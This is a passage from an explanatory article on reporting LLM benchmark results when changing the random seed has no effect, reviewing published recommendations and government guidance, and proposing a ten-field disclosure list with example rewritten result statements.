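Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for small benchmarks and releasing the code, prompts, model outputs and a software container that recreates the environment. The outputs are the most useful of these for diagnosing a zero spread, because anyone can compare them. The seed rule is less useful, since ten greedy runs with ten seeds would satisfy it.

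Blackwell and colleagues list the conditions that evaluators should record: benchmark size, model, version, API, parameters, number of repeats, date and the method for calculating uncertainty. They also advise using temperature 0 with a fixed seed to reduce the number of repeats needed. An evaluator who follows this advice will record a seed but doesn't have to say what it did. In their appendix, Blackwell and colleagues do better in one case, noting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't accept a seed. A short note like this stops readers from assuming the seed had an effect when it couldn't have.

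Verma proposes a much more detailed run record with four layers: the identity of the model and data, the software and hardware, the execution path (including precision, caching and decoding), and the method that turned text into a score. With this record, someone else can rerun the evaluation under the same conditions. For an exact replay, Verma recommends also saving the order of requests, the composition of batches, and the states of the cache and random number generators.

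When reseeding has no effect, Verma also recommends that evaluators estimate variation by using separate slices of the data or by repeating the run under different execution conditions. Both methods are sensible, but the first measures item-sampling error and the second measures numerical variation. Neither shows how much the score would vary if the model sampled its answers.

Another weakness of the sample record is its single seed field, which is labeled necessary but not sufficient under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding doesn't need a decoding seed. The seed is necessary if it also selects the few-shot examples, but readers can't tell from a single field whether it does.

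### Government guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026) gives outside evaluators joint guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends running several trials per question, documenting why the temperature, `top_p` and `top_k` were chosen, and logging in full both the model's answers and the grader's decisions. It also warns that batching can make outputs vary even at temperature 0.

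The guidance therefore covers outputs that vary when sampling is off, but not sampled outputs that stay the same when the seed changes. Its list of sampling parameters omits the seed. An evaluator who keeps the recommended logs could detect this problem from them, but the guidance gives no reason to check for it.

The International Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. A pipeline whose seed has no effect can be perfectly reproducible, so it could easily meet the reproducibility requirement.

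The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on the draft until the end of March. According to one response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers two sources of variation, the sampling of answers and the choice of questions, and treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

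The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They compare two agents with the same accuracy. One always fails the same tasks, so its developers can work on those, while the other fails different tasks in every run. A single run can't distinguish them. In their study of 14 models, they ran every task five times.

This test fails if changing the seed has no effect. The evaluator would then unknowingly record the same run of the unpredictable agent five times, and the agent would fail the same tasks each time, exactly as the predictable one does. A rule that requires five runs therefore also needs a check that the runs were independent.

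### What published papers report

Misleading uses of seeds predate current language models. In 2022, Steven Bethard reviewed 85 computational linguistics papers and judged that more than half used random seeds in risky ways, such as fixing a single seed to make results replicable. His review mainly covered training seeds.

Pape and colleagues measured how often papers identify the software that ran the model. They collected more than 35,000 papers accepted at five major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to find 9,018 whose authors had run open models themselves.

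| Papers or repositories | Number | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers without a link to code | 2,257 | 820 (36%) named the inference engine |
| Papers whose GitHub repository was deleted or had no code | 460 | 180 (39%) named the engine |
| GitHub repositories with code | 5,638 | 3,860 (68%) listed the software they depend on |

In the first two groups together, 1,717 papers, or 19% of those that ran models locally, provided neither working code nor the name of the engine. Pape and colleagues say that over a third of released repositories had no defined environment, but this is true only if you count the 460 without code. Among repositories with code, the share was 32%.

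These figures don't show how many papers overall name their engine, because the published results give that count only for papers without usable code. The 68% is also a generous measure of disclosure, because a dependency file may list vLLM without a version number, and the version can determine what happens when no seed is given.

Even when code exists, others may not be able to rerun it easily. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites a review of 24 benchmarks in which 17 had no easy-to-run script for replicating the published results.

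Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled the settings that developers had used to test 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024. The number of answers per question ranged from 1 to 64, and the temperature from 0 to 0.7. For two versions of the model s1.1, their table lists 64 answers per question at temperature 0. Those answers could differ only through numerical effects, unless the software treated temperature 0 unusually. A reader who saw only "average of 64" would probably assume the developers had sampled 64 times.

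### A minimum disclosure list

The next table lists ten fields that would let a reader interpret the invented benchmark. The example entries describe the five corrected runs at temperature 0.8.

| Field | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| What the seed controlled | Decoding only; a different seed for every request | "Five seeds" could also mean five training runs or five sets of few-shot examples |
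| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.8, `top_p` 1, no `top_k` limit, at most 2,048 tokens, as logged by the engine | They show whether the sampler had a choice and whether answers could finish |
| Runs and samples | 5 runs, 1 answer per question in each | An average over five answers differs from the best of five |
| Engine and version | vLLM 0.10.2 | Default seeds, added prompt tokens and seed handling differ between engines and versions |
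| Hardware and precision | One A100 GPU, BF16 | Both affect rounding |
| Batch policy | Up to 64 requests at once; batch-invariant mode off; prefix cache on; no stored responses | Batches can change greedy answers, and stored responses can make runs identical |
| Backend fingerprint and date | Container hash; start and end dates | Software can change while the model's name stays the same |
| Grader | Exact match on the final letter, with the parser's version | A grader can add variation or hide it |
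| Identical outputs | Same text in all five runs on 3 of 500 questions; same verdict on 406 | It shows whether the runs really differed |
| Error bar | Standard error across questions, 1.8 points; covers question choice and decoding | A "±" can also mean the spread between runs, or a 95% margin |

Decoding settings can change the average score as well as the spread. When Blackwell and colleagues switched GPT-3.5 Turbo from its default settings to temperature 0 with a fixed seed, its score on their larger benchmark rose from 55% to 59%. Two evaluators who reported only the model name could easily have obtained scores four points apart.

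The hardware field matters most for small benchmarks with long answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to eight points across clusters. Decoding noise could explain part of this difference. If each score was an average over ten seeds, their usual number for this benchmark, the highest and lowest of the five scores would typically differ by about four points by chance.

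The grader field can explain small spreads that seem to come from the model. In Pape and colleagues' greedy runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had zero spread across 12 seeds on three benchmarks in all five engines and the reference library. On the fourth benchmark, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA Verified, the five engines and the library all had spreads of 0.08 to 0.24 points. The most likely source is the grader, because evaluators normally use a language model to mark SimpleQA answers.

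The same experiment shows why the error bar needs a clear label. With vLLM, a larger reasoning model scored 69.28 ± 2.56 on GPQA over 12 seeds, again with greedy decoding and one request at a time. The spread can't have come from sampling, but a caption of "over 12 seeds" would lead readers to think it did. "12 repeats" would be clearer. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting variation within an engine separately from differences between engines.

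The label should also state whether the interval is for accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions or on the wider population of questions it represents. NIST makes this distinction in its statistical guidance, AI 800-3.

#### Settings that providers hide

Evaluators of hosted models can't complete several of these fields. They usually don't know the hardware, precision or batch size, and some providers don't supply a backend fingerprint. Writing "not disclosed" is better than leaving a field out, because a missing field could also mean that the evaluator forgot to check.

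Pape and colleagues recommend reporting different details depending on how much control the evaluator has. For a hosted model, they ask for the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, all request parameters and any fingerprint the service returns. For a gateway that distributes requests among providers, they also ask for the routing rules, the provider that handled each request if the gateway reveals it, and whether the gateway could retry a request or switch models.

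When the evaluator can't keep the model's version fixed, Pape and colleagues recommend describing the result as time-dependent and repeating important evaluations. The date is especially important in this case because it may be the only way to connect a changed score with a change in the service. If the provider doesn't accept seeds, the evaluator should report "five repetitions" instead of "five seeds".

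#### Checklists without tests

Evaluators can complete a reporting form without anyone having tested the pipeline. Carro and colleagues argue that documents written after an evaluation can hide questionable practices and give "a false sense of quality". They recommend that evaluators register their plan in advance and explain any later changes, as medical researchers do for clinical trials.

Registration makes it harder to hide unfavourable results, but it wouldn't reveal an inert seed. An evaluator could register a plan for five seeds, follow it exactly and still run the same experiment five times. To detect this, the plan would have to include a test that should produce different outputs, such as the positive control described earlier.

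The identical-outputs field helps because the evaluator has to calculate it from the answers. An evaluator can copy "temperature 0.8, five seeds" from the command line without opening the results, but has to compare the runs to write "same text on 500 of 500 questions". Anyone who saw that figure at temperature 0.8 would investigate immediately. The comparison needs no new runs and takes a few seconds.

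Software could also automate the check. Verma suggests rejecting any run whose record lacks required fields or identifies the model only by a label that can change, such as "main". The software could also stop with an error when runs with different seeds return identical long answers at a temperature above 0.

### The invented result, rewritten

Each explanation for 70.0 ± 0.0 needs a different statement. If the decoder was greedy and nothing else varied, the evaluator could write:

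> The model scored 70.0% (350 of 500) in one deterministic run with greedy decoding, so a seed is not applicable. Four repeats on the same machine gave identical text on all 500 questions. The 95% interval for similar questions is 65.8% to 73.9%.

The statement leaves out "± 0.0" because readers would mistake it for a measurement of the seed's effect. It reports the repeats as evidence that the pipeline was deterministic, without counting them as extra samples.

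If the model sampled but the seed never reached the engine, the evaluator should fix the fault and run the benchmark again:

> The mean score was 69.9% over five runs at temperature 0.8, with a different seed for every request. The standard deviation between runs was 0.9 points, and the 95% interval for similar questions is 66.3% to 73.5%. This result replaces an earlier one of 70.0 ± 0.0, for which the harness did not send the seed to the engine.

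The correction is worth publishing even though the average barely changed, because other people may have used the same harness. If the evaluator can't run the benchmark again, the original data still support a narrower statement: "70.0% (350 of 500), one sampled run at temperature 0.8; four further runs repeated the same random draws."

The remaining possibility is that the draws changed and the score stayed the same. Suppose only two questions could go either way, and each run happened to get exactly one of them right:

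> The score was 70.0% in each of five runs at temperature 0.8, with a different seed for every request. The text differed between runs on 497 of 500 questions, and the verdict differed on 2. The 95% interval for the score on similar questions is 66.0% to 74.0%. The runs did not cover other prompts or engines.

Only this version supports a claim of robustness, and it names the change that the score withstood.

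These statements are short enough for a table note. The remaining fields can go in an appendix or a file that accompanies the results.

### Which fields come first

The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. When scores show a suspicious zero spread across seeds, the most useful fields to report are the decoding settings, what the seed controlled and the share of identical outputs. Together, these usually show which of the three explanations applies.

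The number of questions and the error-bar method come next, because a reader needs them to judge how far the result applies beyond the benchmark, and they take no extra work to report. The number of runs means little unless the reader knows whether the runs were independent.

The importance of each detail depends on the purpose of the report. When two models are only a point or two apart, the engine and its version are essential, because a difference in default settings could account for the whole gap. For a hosted model, the equivalent details are the provider, exact model identifier and date. Reproducing the exact text also requires the hardware, precision and batch policy, but these matter less to a reader who only wants to know whether a large difference is real.

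An evaluator who has time to prepare only one additional file should publish the raw answer and verdict for every question in every run. Readers can use it to calculate the share of identical outputs, recompute the error bar and make paired comparisons with other models. Benchmarks with secret questions may not allow this, since the answers could reveal the questions. In that case, the evaluator can publish a hash of each long answer. Hashes don't protect single-letter answers, because anyone can hash all the possible letters and compare. For those, the evaluator should publish only the number of matches.
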